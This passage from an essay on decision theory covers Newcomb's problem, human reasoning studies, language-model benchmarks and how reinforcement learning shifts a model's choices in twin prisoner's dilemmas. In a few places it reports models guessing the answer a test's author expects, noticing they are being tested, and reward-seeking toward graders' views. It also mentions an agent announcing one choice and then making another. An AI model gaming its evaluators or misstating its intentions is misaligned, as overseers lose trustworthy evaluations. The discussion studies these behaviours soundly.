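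This reasoning fails in at least one case where we can check it. In this problem, one person in 1,000 has AIDS, and a test always detects it but also gives a positive result for 5 percent of people without it. A person chosen at random tests positive. Testing 1,000 people would produce about one true positive and 50 false ones, so the chance that this person has AIDS is just under 2 percent. Stanovich and West found that students who put the chance above 90 percent had higher ability scores than those who put it below 10 percent. Explaining the standard answer to students did not produce a strong shift towards it either. Stanovich and West noted that some theorists dispute the standard answer to such problems, but there is little room for dispute when the person is chosen at random, so the result suggests that abler people can share an error.

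In *The understanding/acceptance principle*, Hardman (2001) doubted that the principle could help decide between rival normative theories, and saw little evidence that anyone had applied it successfully. One result from Nielsen and Rehbeck's online study supports this doubt. They tested whether participants check an intuitive answer before accepting it. Among those with below-average scores, 36 percent changed their lottery choices to fit independence, a principle that most decision theorists accept, and 17 percent dropped independence. Those with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either (27 and 30 percent). If careful thinkers are the better guides, this is mild evidence against independence.

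Maggie Toplak and Stanovich included Newcomb's problem in a 2002 study of disjunctive reasoning, the habit of working through each possible state of the world before choosing. Shafir and Tversky had explained one-boxing as a failure to do this. But a researcher who scores two-boxing as the successful answer has already assumed that dominance reasoning applies. A link between two-boxing and ability would also be hard to interpret, because people who do well on tests may find it easier to compare the columns of a payoff table, and so be inclined to take both boxes whether or not dominance reasoning applies.

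The evidential case for cooperating with strangers depends on social projection. Stanovich and West found no association between ability and one form of it, the tendency to expect others to share one's opinions. This doesn't support the idea that people reason this way because they are less able.

### Dominance in the prisoner's dilemma

The experiment in *Mistakes versus Preferences in Games*, by Tosun and Navarro-Martinez, seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing the dispute between CDT and EDT in this way. They recruited 450 people to play ten games like the prisoner's dilemma for money. Participants first considered two rules and decided whether to let each one determine their choices. The first rule was always to play the dominant strategy, which here means defecting. The second was to play a strategy that leaves both players better off if both play it. After the games, participants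 saw any conflicts between their choices and the rules they had endorsed, and could revise either.

The conference abstract *Mistakes versus Preferences in Economic Games* describes an experiment in which participants went against dominance in 31 percent of their initial choices. Only 21 percent of these choices were mistakes, meaning that participants later changed them to fit the dominance rule. In a second experiment, where participants could contribute to a shared fund that benefited everyone, 77 percent of choices went against dominance, and only 4 percent of those were mistakes.

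This result does not clearly favor EDT, even though EDT sometimes recommends cooperating in such games. The second rule appealed to what is good for both players, not to what one player's choice indicates about the other's. A participant who cares about her partner's winnings can reject the first rule and still be a committed causalist, because defecting is no longer dominant once she counts those winnings. Newcomb's problem avoids this difficulty because it has no other player whose winnings a participant might care about.

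### A direct test

A direct test would give people Newcomb's problem, let them read arguments, and then offer them a new pair of boxes. One box could hold a sure $1 and the other either $10 or nothing, with a predictor that has been right 70 percent of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers. Under EDT, taking one box is then worth $7 and taking both is worth $4, while under CDT taking both is still better by $1. Participants should see the predictor's record and estimate the probability that their choice affects what is in the second box, since anyone who puts it above 10 percent has a causal reason to take only that box.

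The experimenter must fill the second pair of boxes before participants read the arguments, and the predictor must forecast the choice they make after reading. The predictor's track record should also come from earlier participants who read the same material. Otherwise, someone who has just changed her mind could reason that the predictor had foreseen only her old view. Her new choice would then be weak evidence about what is in the box, and EDT might recommend taking both.

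The experimenter would assign people at random to read one of these:

- the case for taking both boxes
- the case for taking one
- both cases, in random order
- a deliberately bad argument for one of the choices
- a history of the puzzle with no arguments in it

The first two groups would show how far one-sided teaching can move people, and the last two would show how often people switch out of deference or simply because they get a second chance. The group that reads both cases matters most. Its members should explain each argument in their own words, so that judges who do not know what they chose can rate how well they understood it. They should answer anonymously, and answer again a month later.

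Participants should also be able to reject the principles behind the arguments. One principle might be to ignore anything your choice cannot affect, and the other to choose the act that would be the best news. After endorsing either, a participant would see a case where it has an awkward result. Supporters of the first would see Elga's case of Professor Causey, who keeps touching outlets that shock him, and supporters of the second would see the smoking lesion. They could then drop the principle, accept the result or look for a relevant difference between the cases.

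Even a clear result would need careful interpretation. Suppose that 28 people switch after reading both cases, 20 of them to two boxes and eight to one, and that people who switch in this situation move to the rational choice 60 percent of the time. If they switch independently, the likelihood ratio in favor of two-boxing is

(0.6 / 0.4)^(20 − 8) ≈ 130

But all 28 people read the same two texts, and one may be better written than the other. If this produces a correlation of 0.1 between their choices, those choices provide less evidence than eight independent choices would, and the ratio falls to about 4. Experimenters could reduce the problem by asking many writers to produce their own version of each argument.

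The 60 percent is also a guess. Experimenters could estimate it using problems where the right answer is known, such as the one about the AIDS test. They would show each person arguments for both the right answer and a wrong one, and count how often those who switch end up with the right one. The true figure may be lower than 60 percent, since Stanovich and West's students barely moved towards the right answer to the AIDS test problem even after reading the argument for it.

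## What language models choose and say

Nobody seems to have run such a test on people, but researchers have done something similar with language models. They test how well a model understands the rival decision theories, then ask what it would do itself. Models that do better on the first part tend to give fewer answers that agree with CDT. Whether this counts against CDT depends on why it happens.

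### Testing understanding and attitudes

A team at the AI safety organization Redwood Research created the main test, DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark). According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, it has 537 handmade multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, most written by Caspar Oesterheld. There are 407 capability questions with an agreed correct answer, such as what CDT recommends in a particular story. The other 130 are attitude questions, such as whether to take one box. Random guessing would get 40 percent of the capability questions right.

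Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues reported in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (August 2026) that Claude Fable 5 answered 98 percent of the capability questions correctly, missing about eight.

But a model may know exactly what CDT and EDT recommend and still be a mediocre judge of the arguments for either. Cooper and colleagues also had models rate arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI risk, and compared the ratings with those of human experts. Even the best models still score well below the test's estimated ceiling.

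Oesterheld and colleagues found in 2024 that models with higher capability scores gave more evidential answers to the attitude questions. The same pattern appears in Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of a single model. The correlation between capability scores and avoiding causal answers is 0.97 among Anthropic's models, 0.55 among OpenAI's, and 0.80 across all developers. Anthropic's *System Cards* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) do not list a decision theory evaluation in their contents.

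Some attitude questions measure more than an attitude to decision theory. In one, an AI assistant notices that a programmer's code will train an agent to behave more as CDT recommends, and the model is asked whether the assistant must warn her. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, answered no all four times. That counts as a causal answer, but someone who rejects CDT could also think no warning is needed.

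### Evidential or functional answers

EDT and FDT agree on most of the attitude questions, so a high evidential score could equally come from a model that follows FDT. Anthropic looked for signs of this in the reasoning Mythos 5 wrote before answering. When set to reason for as long as possible, the model mentioned FDT in most cases. In 102 transcripts it explicitly worked out what FDT or a closely related theory would recommend.

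| What Mythos 5 concluded about FDT | Transcripts | Chose FDT's answer |
|---|---|---|
| It agrees with EDT and not with CDT | 90 | 90 |
| It agrees with CDT and not with EDT | 12 | 10 |

The second row matters most, because a consistent follower of EDT would not have chosen FDT's answer in any of those 12 cases. In one of them, called XOR blackmail, you may be facing a scandal that would cost you $150 million. A perfect predictor sends you a letter asking for $100 million if exactly one of two things is true: there is a scandal, or you would pay on receiving the letter. If the letter arrives and you pay, you can infer that there is no scandal, so you lose $100 million, but if you refuse, you can infer that there is one, and you lose $150 million. EDT therefore recommends paying, although paying does not prevent a scandal.

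CDT and FDT recommend refusing. To see what is at stake for FDT, suppose that the chance of a scandal is 1 percent. People who would pay get the letter whenever there is no scandal, and people who would refuse get it only when there is one. Their average losses, in millions of dollars, are

- would pay: 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 150 = 100.5
- would refuse: 0.01 × 150 = 1.5

EDT would also recommend refusing if you could choose a policy before the letter came, so the theories disagree only after you have read it.

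Mythos 5 refused to pay and criticized EDT's answer as "managing the news". But it recognized the problem from the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares, recalled that they favor refusing, and noted that the "expected answer" was no. It may have been following FDT, or working out which answer the question's author wanted. Anthropic acknowledges that the model's awareness of being tested may have influenced its choice.

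The counts have other weaknesses. No expert had labeled what FDT recommends on each question, so Anthropic relied on the model's own opinion. The model could have settled on an answer first and then convinced itself that FDT recommended it. The 102 transcripts are also those in which Mythos 5 chose to consider FDT, and it may have favored the theory more in those than in the rest.

Claude Opus 4.7's answers fit the FDT interpretation less well. The model did not give the fully evidential answer on 33 attitude questions, but 16 of those also measured something else, like the one about the programmer. FDT and EDT agreed on 13 of the other 17, so following FDT can't explain why the model departed from EDT there. One of the 13 resembled the smoking lesion, and the model chose the equivalent of not smoking, against FDT's advice.

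### Asking models directly

For the mid-2025 post *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, the blogger jacktlab asked nine models whether they would take one box or two. All nine chose one box, although a model from Mistral first objected that it had no preferences. Some gave reasons that few people could give. DeepSeek-R1, for example, replied that it was deterministic, so a predictor with a model of its reasoning could foresee its choice.

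Seven newer models also chose one box in an informal poll in early 2026: Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3, Grok 4, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max. They were then asked whether they would still do so if the million dollars were reduced to $1,001. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes. Gemini kept its answer but became much less confident, and Qwen declined to give a personal answer.

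It is tempting to conclude that the two models that switched had no principle and were simply drawn to the large prize. But the threshold derived earlier gives a different verdict. With a prize of $1,001 and a sure $1,000, EDT recommends one box only if the predictor's accuracy exceeds

(1 + 1,000/1,001) / 2 ≈ 0.9995

DeepSeek assumed an accuracy of 99 percent, which gives

- V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99
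- V(two boxes) = 0.01 × $2,001 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $1,010.01

So EDT recommends switching to two-boxing. FDT does too if the predictor is equally accurate about both choices, because the expected payoffs are then the same. Claude argued that one-boxing still wins, $1,001 to $1,000, but that is right only if the predictor is almost perfect. Grok calculated that one box was worth about $990 and two about $1,010, and still took one box. None of the three theories supports that choice, so Grok seems to have stuck with a familiar answer.

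The poll also included the smoking lesion. Qwen again declined, and the other six said they would smoke, though Kimi was not very confident. FDT gives the same combination of answers, but the tickle defence makes this only weak evidence that the models follow FDT rather than EDT. Each model answered the questions in a single conversation, so its earlier answers may have influenced later ones.

In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each gave FDT as the correct decision theory in 100 out of 100 answers. Their answers were stable, but they are not 200 independent judgments. If a model always gives the same answer, the correlation between its answers is effectively 1, so by the survey formula given earlier, 100 of them count as one.

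A model that answers one question consistently may not answer another consistently. In a separate informal test, Claude Fable took both boxes when asked in the standard way, but took one when told to ignore the consensus among philosophers. Its first answer seems to have been partly deference to experts.

jacktlab raises another difficulty, which is that an agent facing an imperfect predictor has a reason to advertise that it will take one box and then take both. What a model recommends in conversation may not be what it does when it has something to gain.

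### Playing against a similar opponent

A game gives some idea of what models do as well as what they say. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar its opponent was, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten, and collected ten choices at each level. When they said nothing about similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost every time.

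| Model | What happened as the stated similarity rose |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 | Went from always defecting to always cooperating |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Always defected |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, then fell back to 0% |
| GPT-4o | Mixed its choices at every level and cooperated slightly more as similarity rose |

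This is close to the experiment suggested earlier for people, which keeps the payoffs fixed and varies only how similar the players are. The six models in the first row began to cooperate every time at a similarity score between 60 and 80 percent. Whether EDT would recommend cooperating at that point depends on what the score means.

In the earlier game, players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. If a score of s is the probability that the other player makes the same choice, cooperating has the higher expected payoff when s is above 75 percent. But in explaining their choices, the models more often assumed that an opponent who did not copy them would defect. Cooperating is then worth 2 × s on average and defecting is always worth 1, so the threshold is 50 percent. Switching at 60 or 80 percent is roughly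 what one would expect from a player unsure which of these the score meant.

Kindness and a sense of fairness are less plausible explanations for cooperation by the models than for cooperation by people. Kundu and colleagues used another model to classify the reasons in the players' written reasoning. Maximizing the player's own payoff was an important consideration for every model, while concern for the players' joint welfare was mostly absent. As the similarity score rose, the transcripts more often included the argument that two players who reason alike will reach the same conclusion, which appeared in up to 96 percent of them. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat its opponent as a separate decision-maker that it could not influence, and it defected even at a similarity score of 100 percent, as CDT recommends. A model's written reasoning may not reveal what produced its choice, but here the reasons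 were consistent with the choices.

A further test casts doubt on whether all six models were weighing evidence. Kundu and colleagues told five of them where the similarity score came from. In some cases it measured only how well two random sequences of coin tosses or die rolls matched. Such a score can't help predict an opponent's choice, so no theory would treat it as a reason to cooperate. Gemini and Claude responded to it anyway. DeepSeek and Gemma recognized that it was noise, but they still cooperated about 25 and 67 percent of the time, respectively, when it reached 100 percent. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

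We should subtract a model's response to an irrelevant cue before counting the rest as evidential reasoning, as with Naito and Shirado's random device. By that measure, DeepSeek and Gemma show stronger signs than Gemini of responding to the evidence.

Some of the results also depend on how the prompt was worded. Several models cooperated less when the score measured how different the players were instead of how similar. Claude's sudden return to defection disappeared once the prompt said which set of questions the score came from. Each level had only ten choices, so when a model's observed rate is 70 percent, its true rate could be from about 35 to 93 percent.

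The models then played each other with scores based on how often their answers to real test questions agreed. With scores from questions on moral reasoning and personality, they achieved a little over 70 percent of the possible gain from cooperation. With scores from Newcomb-like problems, they achieved only about 43 percent, although Kundu and colleagues had expected those problems to be among the most relevant. The models responded more to how high a score was than to what it measured.

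Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026) told models whether their opponent would reach the same conclusion. According to Kundu and colleagues, cooperation depended on whether the players expected to share their reasoning, not on whether they were the same model. We would expect this under EDT and FDT, and it counts against the explanation that models simply prefer their own kind. Meulemans and colleagues (2026) gave models no similarity score, so the models had to infer similarity from records of past interactions.

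These results don't settle whether models that endorse FDT also cooperate with their copies, because they come from different models. GPT-5.6 Sol named FDT every time, while GPT 5.4 mini, a small model, defected every time. In some pilot tests, jacktlab found that models were less likely to cooperate in the twin prisoner's dilemma than to take one box in Newcomb's problem, even though EDT and FDT recommend both. Newcomb's problem is much more famous, so a model could have learned the popular answer without learning the principle behind it.

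### Why abler models give fewer causal answers

The explanation most favorable to EDT and FDT is that better reasoners can see what is wrong with CDT. This applies Stanovich and West's understanding/acceptance principle to machines, and it has the same weakness as it does for people, because more and less able reasoners may also differ in other ways that affect their choices.

All models may have the same preference, with the weaker ones expressing it less reliably. Suppose that every model gives the evidential answer 80 percent of the time when it understands a two-option question, and guesses at random when it does not. A model that understands half the questions will give the evidential answer 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 50 = 65 percent of the time, and a model that understands them all will give it 80 percent of the time. Evidential answers would then increase with ability even though every model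 had the same preference.

Oesterheld and colleagues checked for this by taking into account how well each model answered capability questions about the same story. Models that were more capable overall still gave more evidential answers. That makes the explanation less likely, but a handful of questions measures understanding only roughly, and overall ability may partly reflect understanding that the questions miss.

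Training text is a more serious alternative explanation. As jacktlab points out, models that only repeated what academic philosophers say should lean toward two-boxing. But models also learn from LessWrong and from text influenced by it, where one-boxing is far more popular and many writers defend FDT. We would expect a model trained heavily on that material to name FDT a hundred times out of a hundred. More capable models may be better at remembering the material, or at recognizing which answer someone asking about Newcomb's problem is likely to want, as Mythos 5 did with the blackmail letter.

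The companies also adjust their models after this first stage of training, often by rewarding answers that human raters or other models prefer. Raters may like one-boxing because it sounds cooperative, or because people who work at AI companies are more likely than philosophers to have read LessWrong. Training at this stage can change a model's attitudes. Kimi K2.6, for example, became more favorable to CDT after practice in games against its own copies. If companies also train their models on the output of competitors' models, one company's preference could spread to the others, and the agreement among seven or nine models would be much weaker evidence than it appears.

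Differences between companies fit these explanations a little better than the first. If good reasoning alone turned models against CDT, we would expect the link between capability and attitudes to be about as strong at OpenAI as at Anthropic, although the correlation also depends on how widely each company's models differ in ability. Among Anthropic's leading models, attitudes correlate as strongly with release date as with capability, at 0.97. Newer models reason better, but their training text and raters also differ.

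The best evidence for the reasoning explanation is that when Anthropic had its models reason more before answering, they scored higher on capability and gave evidential answers more often. Each model's training text and raters were the same at every level of reasoning, so they cannot directly account for the difference. But extra reasoning also gives a model more opportunity to recall a paper, guess the expected answer, or avoid careless mistakes. A separate analysis of the newest models found the effect of extra reasoning on attitudes too noisy to interpret.

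The overall correlation is therefore only weak evidence against CDT, with a likelihood ratio slightly above 1. We would expect a similar correlation if CDT were wrong and more capable models could detect the error, but also if CDT were right and those models had learned a popular argument against it. The finding that the same model gives more evidential answers when it reasons more is somewhat stronger evidence, but it doesn't favor EDT over FDT because DTBench has so few questions on which the two theories disagree.

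Developers could separate these explanations by training two models the same way, except that they remove every discussion of Newcomb-like problems from one model's training text. They would then teach both models neutral definitions of the theories. If the model trained without those discussions still turned against CDT as it became more capable, the discussions could not be the main reason. Testing each model before and after raters reward its answers would show what the raters contributed.

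Researchers without access to a model's training could test it with unfamiliar stories whose numbers are close to the points where the theories' recommendations change. If a predictor is right 70 percent of the time, EDT and FDT both recommend the equivalent of one-boxing only when the possible prize is more than 2.5 times the sure sum. A model that follows either theory should take both when the possible prize is $2,400 and the sure sum is $1,000, but only the possible prize when it rises to $2,600. A model that has only learned to say "one box" will not switch. The stories should also include disguised versions of cases like XOR blackmail, where EDT and FDT recommend different choices.

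Passing these tests would show that a model applies a theory, but it would not be evidence that the theory is correct. For that, we would need to know how often more capable models abandon a mistake that is common in their training text. As with people, researchers could estimate this using questions that have a known answer but that most people who write about them get wrong. If more capable models usually answer these questions correctly, then a shift away from the dominant view in their training text would be some evidence against that view. For Newcomb's problem, we would still have to establish which view is dominant, since the text includes writing by academic philosophers and LessWrong readers, who tend to favor opposite answers.

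## How training changes the decision theory a model follows

A model can learn an attitude to decision theory from the text it reads, or from the way its trainers reward it, even if it reads nothing on the subject. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (August 2026) reports that practice at simple games made a model more favorable to CDT, even when it answered abstract questions.

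### The Kimi experiment

The researchers trained Kimi K2.6 with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The task was a twin prisoner's dilemma, in which Kimi K2.6 had to make a single choice, knowing that the other player was the same model with the same weights and prompt.

There were 32 prompts, each with its own story. In one, two stalls at a fair sell the same goods, and each vendor either keeps the standard price or cuts it. In another, each player writes a haiku, and the score depends only on whether the poem mentions a river. No prompt contained words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" or "decision theory", though Kimi reliably recognized the game. These were the usual points for each player (in some prompts a lone defector got 10 instead of 2):

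| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | +1 | −1 |
| Defect | +2 | 0 |

At each step of training, Kimi made 16 attempts at each prompt. The researchers stopped training after 70 steps, when its behavior had settled. In a transcript from the first step, Kimi starts with the dominance argument for cutting the price, then reasons that its copy will reach the same conclusion, and keeps the standard price. In a transcript from the last step, it also notes that the other vendor is a copy, but still follows the dominance argument and cuts the price.

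When the researchers asked Kimi 1,000 times for its favorite decision theory, it named CDT 3.4 times as often as before the training. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. The net change of 22 was about 32 percent of the answers that had agreed only with EDT, which implies that there were roughly 69 of these at the start, most of which did not switch.

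Only 3 of the 24 questions were prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Seven involved a predictor and three were abstract, so the change had spread well beyond the games Kimi practiced. Kimi still answered just under 90 percent of the capability questions correctly, and any drop was hard to tell from noise. A model's attitudes can therefore shift a good deal without a clear change in how well it understands the theories.

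The new attitude was inconsistent. When asked whether cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, Kimi answered yes in none of 20 tries before training and in 18 afterwards. When asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behavior in that game, it answered no every time, before and after training. LessWrong's writers mostly recommend cooperating, so someone who had really concluded that cooperating is irrational should have answered yes to both questions. Kimi's written reasoning seemed to move toward agreeing with the forum once the question mentioned it.

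The researchers claim only to have shown that such an effect is possible. They chose a very simple setting where the effect would be easy to produce, and they think it very unlikely that companies train their released models on games this close to the twin prisoner's dilemma. In ordinary training with several agents, the pressure toward CDT may be much weaker and noisier, although there may be far more of that training. A company might also easily override the effect by training for the attitudes it wants. An earlier exploratory run gave broadly similar results, but a thousand answers from a single trained model are little evidence of how much the effect would vary if someone repeated the training on another.

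### Why the training favored defection

Suppose you cooperate with probability p and the other player cooperates with probability q. With these payoffs, your average score is

p × q × 1 + p × (1 − q) × (−1) + (1 − p) × q × 2 = 2q − p

If you treat q as fixed, as in CDT, every increase in p lowers your average score, so you should always defect. But if the other player is a copy of you and you are choosing one policy for both copies, q equals p and your average is 2p − p = p, so you should always cooperate.

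Kimi's training made the first comparison. It graded each attempt by its average score against the other 15 in its group. Suppose that 8 of the 16 cooperate:

- a cooperator averages (7 × 1 + 8 × (−1)) / 15 = −1/15
- a defector averages (8 × 2 + 7 × 0) / 15 = 16/15

The group averages 1/2. The training made attempts more likely if they beat that average and less likely if they fell short, so it favored defecting. The gap of 17/15 is the same for any mixture of cooperators and defectors, so cooperation keeps declining until it has almost vanished.

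Kimi's average reward fell as this happened, which is what the formula predicts, though one commenter thought the drop showed that the training had gone badly wrong. Against an opponent who cooperates 90 percent of the time, a player who also cooperates 90 percent of the time averages 0.9, and one who always defects averages 1.8. The trained model would score higher than the original against any fixed opponent. It scores lower against itself because training has changed its opponent too.

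Training would lead to defection on average even if it graded attempts by their raw scores instead of relative to their group, because defecting attempts score higher and cooperating and defecting cannot both become more likely. Under relative grading, if all 16 attempts cooperate, they all match the group's average and the training reinforces none of them, exactly as if all 16 had defected.

A trainer who wanted cooperation would have to give credit for something else.

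| What the trainer rewards | What the training favors |
|---|---|
| Each attempt's own points | Defecting |
| The two players' total points | Cooperating |
| A whole policy's average against its own copy | Cooperating |

In the second row, cooperating takes one point from the player and gives the copy two, so it raises the total by one whatever the copy does. CDT therefore also recommends cooperating to an agent that wants a high total. A model trained this way could always cooperate with its copies and still follow CDT.

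The third row describes some evolutionary methods. A trainer makes many slightly altered versions of a model, has each play against copies of itself, and keeps the versions with the highest scores. A version that cooperates 90 percent of the time averages a score of 0.9 and one that cooperates 10 percent averages 0.1, so the more cooperative version survives. The same game can therefore push a model toward CDT's usual answer or toward EDT's, depending on how the trainer assigns credit.

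Even defection is not a sure sign of CDT here. Two copies of a language model share a tendency to cooperate, but each makes its own random draw. If Kimi knew that it cooperates exactly 70 percent of the time, its own choice would tell it nothing more about its copy, and EDT would recommend defecting. EDT also recommends defecting if Kimi thinks every rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. Cooperating would then raise its estimate of the copy's cooperation to two thirds and defecting would lower it to one third, so that

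- V(cooperate) = 2 × 2/3 − 1 = 1/3
- V(defect) = 2 × 1/3 = 2/3

Some commenters who like FDT thought that it, too, should probably recommend defecting in this set-up, so Kimi could have learned to defect and remained an evidentialist or a functionalist. One of them suggested that Kimi moved toward CDT because CDT gives the more straightforward argument for defecting, and because people generally associate CDT with defecting.

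### What learning theory predicts

Mathematical work on learning had already given reason to expect something like this. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied learners whose rewards depend on their policy as well as their actions. In their example of a self-driving car, careful driving may be best on any one day, but once other drivers know that this type of car is always careful, they cut it off.

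In their version of Newcomb's problem, the sure sum is 5 and the possible prize is 10. The predictor knows the agent's policy but not its next choice, and fills the box with the same probability p that the agent takes only that box. The averages are

- one box: 10p
- two boxes: 10p + 5
- the policy as a whole: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

Always taking one box is the best policy and earns 10. But these learners keep a running estimate of each action's reward, and mostly take the action with the higher estimate. A learner that one-boxes 90 percent of the time comes to estimate a reward of 9 for taking one box and 14 for taking both, so it takes both more often. The predictor then fills the box less often. Both estimates fall, but the gap between them stays at 5, and if the learner's behavior settles, it ends up taking both boxes and earning 5.

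Bell and colleagues prove that any such learner that settles on a policy must settle on a "ratifiable" one, meaning that every action the policy takes is the best available given that the agent is following that policy. Unlike one-boxing, two-boxing is ratifiable. The proof assumes that, in the long run, the learner almost always takes the action that looks best, and that its estimates become accurate for all actions, including those it seldom takes. Standard methods meet the second assumption only if the learner keeps trying every action forever. A learner that stops experimenting can get stuck on one-boxing, and it then earns more than it would by two-boxing.

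A ratifiable policy can also be the best one. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death predicts which of two cities you will be in tomorrow and goes there. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability, and no other policy gives you a better chance of survival. Some learners still can't settle on it, because they nearly always take whichever action currently looks best.

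Kimi's training adjusted its choices directly instead of estimating the value of each action, so the theorem does not cover it. Bell and colleagues left such methods for later work. The calculation for Kimi's games still has the same form, because each attempt gets credit for its own score while the policy that produced its opponents stays fixed.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. He argues that an agent will end up following EDT if it repeats the actions that were followed by high rewards in similar problems. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, if the predictor forecasts each choice with 90 percent accuracy, taking one box earns the agent an average of $900,000 and taking both earns $101,000, so it learns to take one box.

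The two results differ in what the predictor tracks. If it forecasts the choice, the learner's records contain the correlation that EDT uses. If it knows only the policy, choices and box contents are uncorrelated while the policy stays the same, but the correlation can reappear when the policy changes. Suppose an agent facing Bell and colleagues' predictor makes 100 choices while one-boxing 90 percent of the time, and another 100 while one-boxing 10 percent of the time.

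| Choices included | Average from one box | Average from two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 9 | 14 |
| Second 100 | 1 | 6 |
| All 200 | 8.2 | 6.8 |

Taking both boxes pays 5 more than taking one in each period, but taking one pays more on average over the whole record, because most of the one-boxing happened while the box was usually full. A learner that averages its entire history will therefore favor one box at this point, while a learner that relies on recent results will favor two. Both repeat what has worked well, but they differ in which past cases they treat as similar enough to count. Evidentialists and causalists disagree about the same thing when they compare the winnings of one-boxers and two-boxers.

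### Whose theory the reward contains

So far the rewards have been points or money. Developers also reward language models according to how a judge rates their answers, and the judge may have a decision theory too. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) asks whether an agent that wants only a high score from an overseer will follow its own decision theory or the overseer's.

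In Newcomb's problem with the usual sums and a predictor that is right 90 percent of the time, an overseer who sees only the agent's choice has to estimate how much money it made. If she uses EDT's formula, she gives a score of 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both. Even an agent that follows CDT will then take one box, since its choice causes the score. If she uses CDT's formula, taking both always scores 1,000 more, so even an EDT agent takes both. But if she counts the money before scoring, the score doesn't depend on her theory, and the agent chooses according to its own theory.

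| What the overseer sees | How she scores | CDT agent takes | EDT agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The choice only | By EDT's formula | One box | One box |
| The choice only | By CDT's formula | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| The money | By the amount | Both boxes | One box |

Once the agent has taken one box, even a causalist overseer agrees that it has probably won the million. If she scores the agent by her honest estimate of its winnings, she trains it to one-box. To train it to two-box, she has to give scores that she knows are poor estimates of what it won.

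The proofs assume that the agent already understands its situation, makes a single decision, and follows either CDT or EDT in pursuing its score. They also assume that the overseer knows everything the agent knows. Actual training satisfies these conditions only roughly. Still, a person who rates a chatbot's answer to Newcomb's problem never sees any money, so the first two rows are the relevant ones. If the raters prefer one-boxing, the model gets a higher score by saying "one box", whatever theory it would otherwise follow.

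Some researchers have instead tried to build an agent that does well against predictors from the start. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested an agent that considers a set of hypotheses, some of which it can't assign probabilities to, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward. In Newcomb's problem, it picked the optimal strategy and earned more than agents based on classical decision theories.

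Caution alone can't explain this. If the agent treated the contents of the box as fixed but unknown, the worst case would be an empty box, so a cautious agent would take both boxes to guarantee $1,000. It can favor taking one box only if its model connects the contents to its policy. The agent starts with a model of the type of environment it is in, so its success doesn't show that a learner would discover this connection unaided. Aryal and colleagues describe the agent as a proof of concept, and it handles only simple problems in which nothing carries over from one choice to the next.

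### What a trained choice is evidence of

Training is a debunking explanation of Kimi's move toward CDT. The scoring rule favored defecting and would have favored it just as much if CDT were false, so the likelihood ratio for the change is 1. Someone who knew only about the change could infer something about how Kimi's trainers assigned credit, but nothing about whether two-boxing is rational.

Kimi can give reasons for its new view, but they add little evidence for it. Before training, its transcripts already contained both the dominance argument and the argument that its copy would reach the same conclusion. Nobody graded these arguments. Training made transcripts that ended in defection more likely, and the dominance argument became more prominent because it tended to lead to defection. A trainer who rewarded the two copies' combined payoff could have made the other argument more prominent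 in the same way.

A model may also learn to predict what its grader wants. OpenAI's alignment blog calls this reward-seeking and compares it to an image classifier that learns to identify which hospital took an X-ray instead of detecting signs of disease. A reward-seeking model's answer to Newcomb's problem is evidence of what it thinks the grader believes. A commenter on *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* suspected that models endorse FDT for a similar reason, since people who bring up such an obscure theory usually like it.

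The same suspicion applies to models that reject CDT. More capable models give fewer causal answers, which is puzzling if reinforcement learning tends to favor CDT. A developer of DTBench suggested in the comments that companies do not yet do much of the training that would favor it. Another reader suggested that models may act as CDT recommends but give non-causal answers. Companies may also reward teams of agents for their joint results, which would remove the pressure to defect. Each explanation concerns how companies train their models, and none requires the models to have detected a flaw in CDT.

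Kimi's original views were not necessarily sounder, because they came from earlier training that may have been no more sensitive to the truth. One commenter proposed telling the trained model exactly what had happened to it and seeing whether it gave up its new view. This resembles the tests in which people reconsider their choices, but the model would be judging its training with dispositions that the training had shaped.

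### Winning in many environments

One reply is that a policy that wins in a wide variety of environments seems to have some merit, even if training on one game with one scoring rule may teach a model anything. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a way to measure an agent's average performance across many environments that can hold a copy of the agent and run it in situations that never arose. One environment, for example, works out what the agent would have done if all its past rewards had been zero. When Newcomb's problem is set up this way, the optimal strategy is to take one box.

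The result depends on which environments go into the average. Return to Kimi's game, and suppose that an agent plays a share c of its games against its own copies and the rest against strangers, who cooperate with probability s. Then

- an agent that always cooperates averages c + (1 − c) × (2s − 1)
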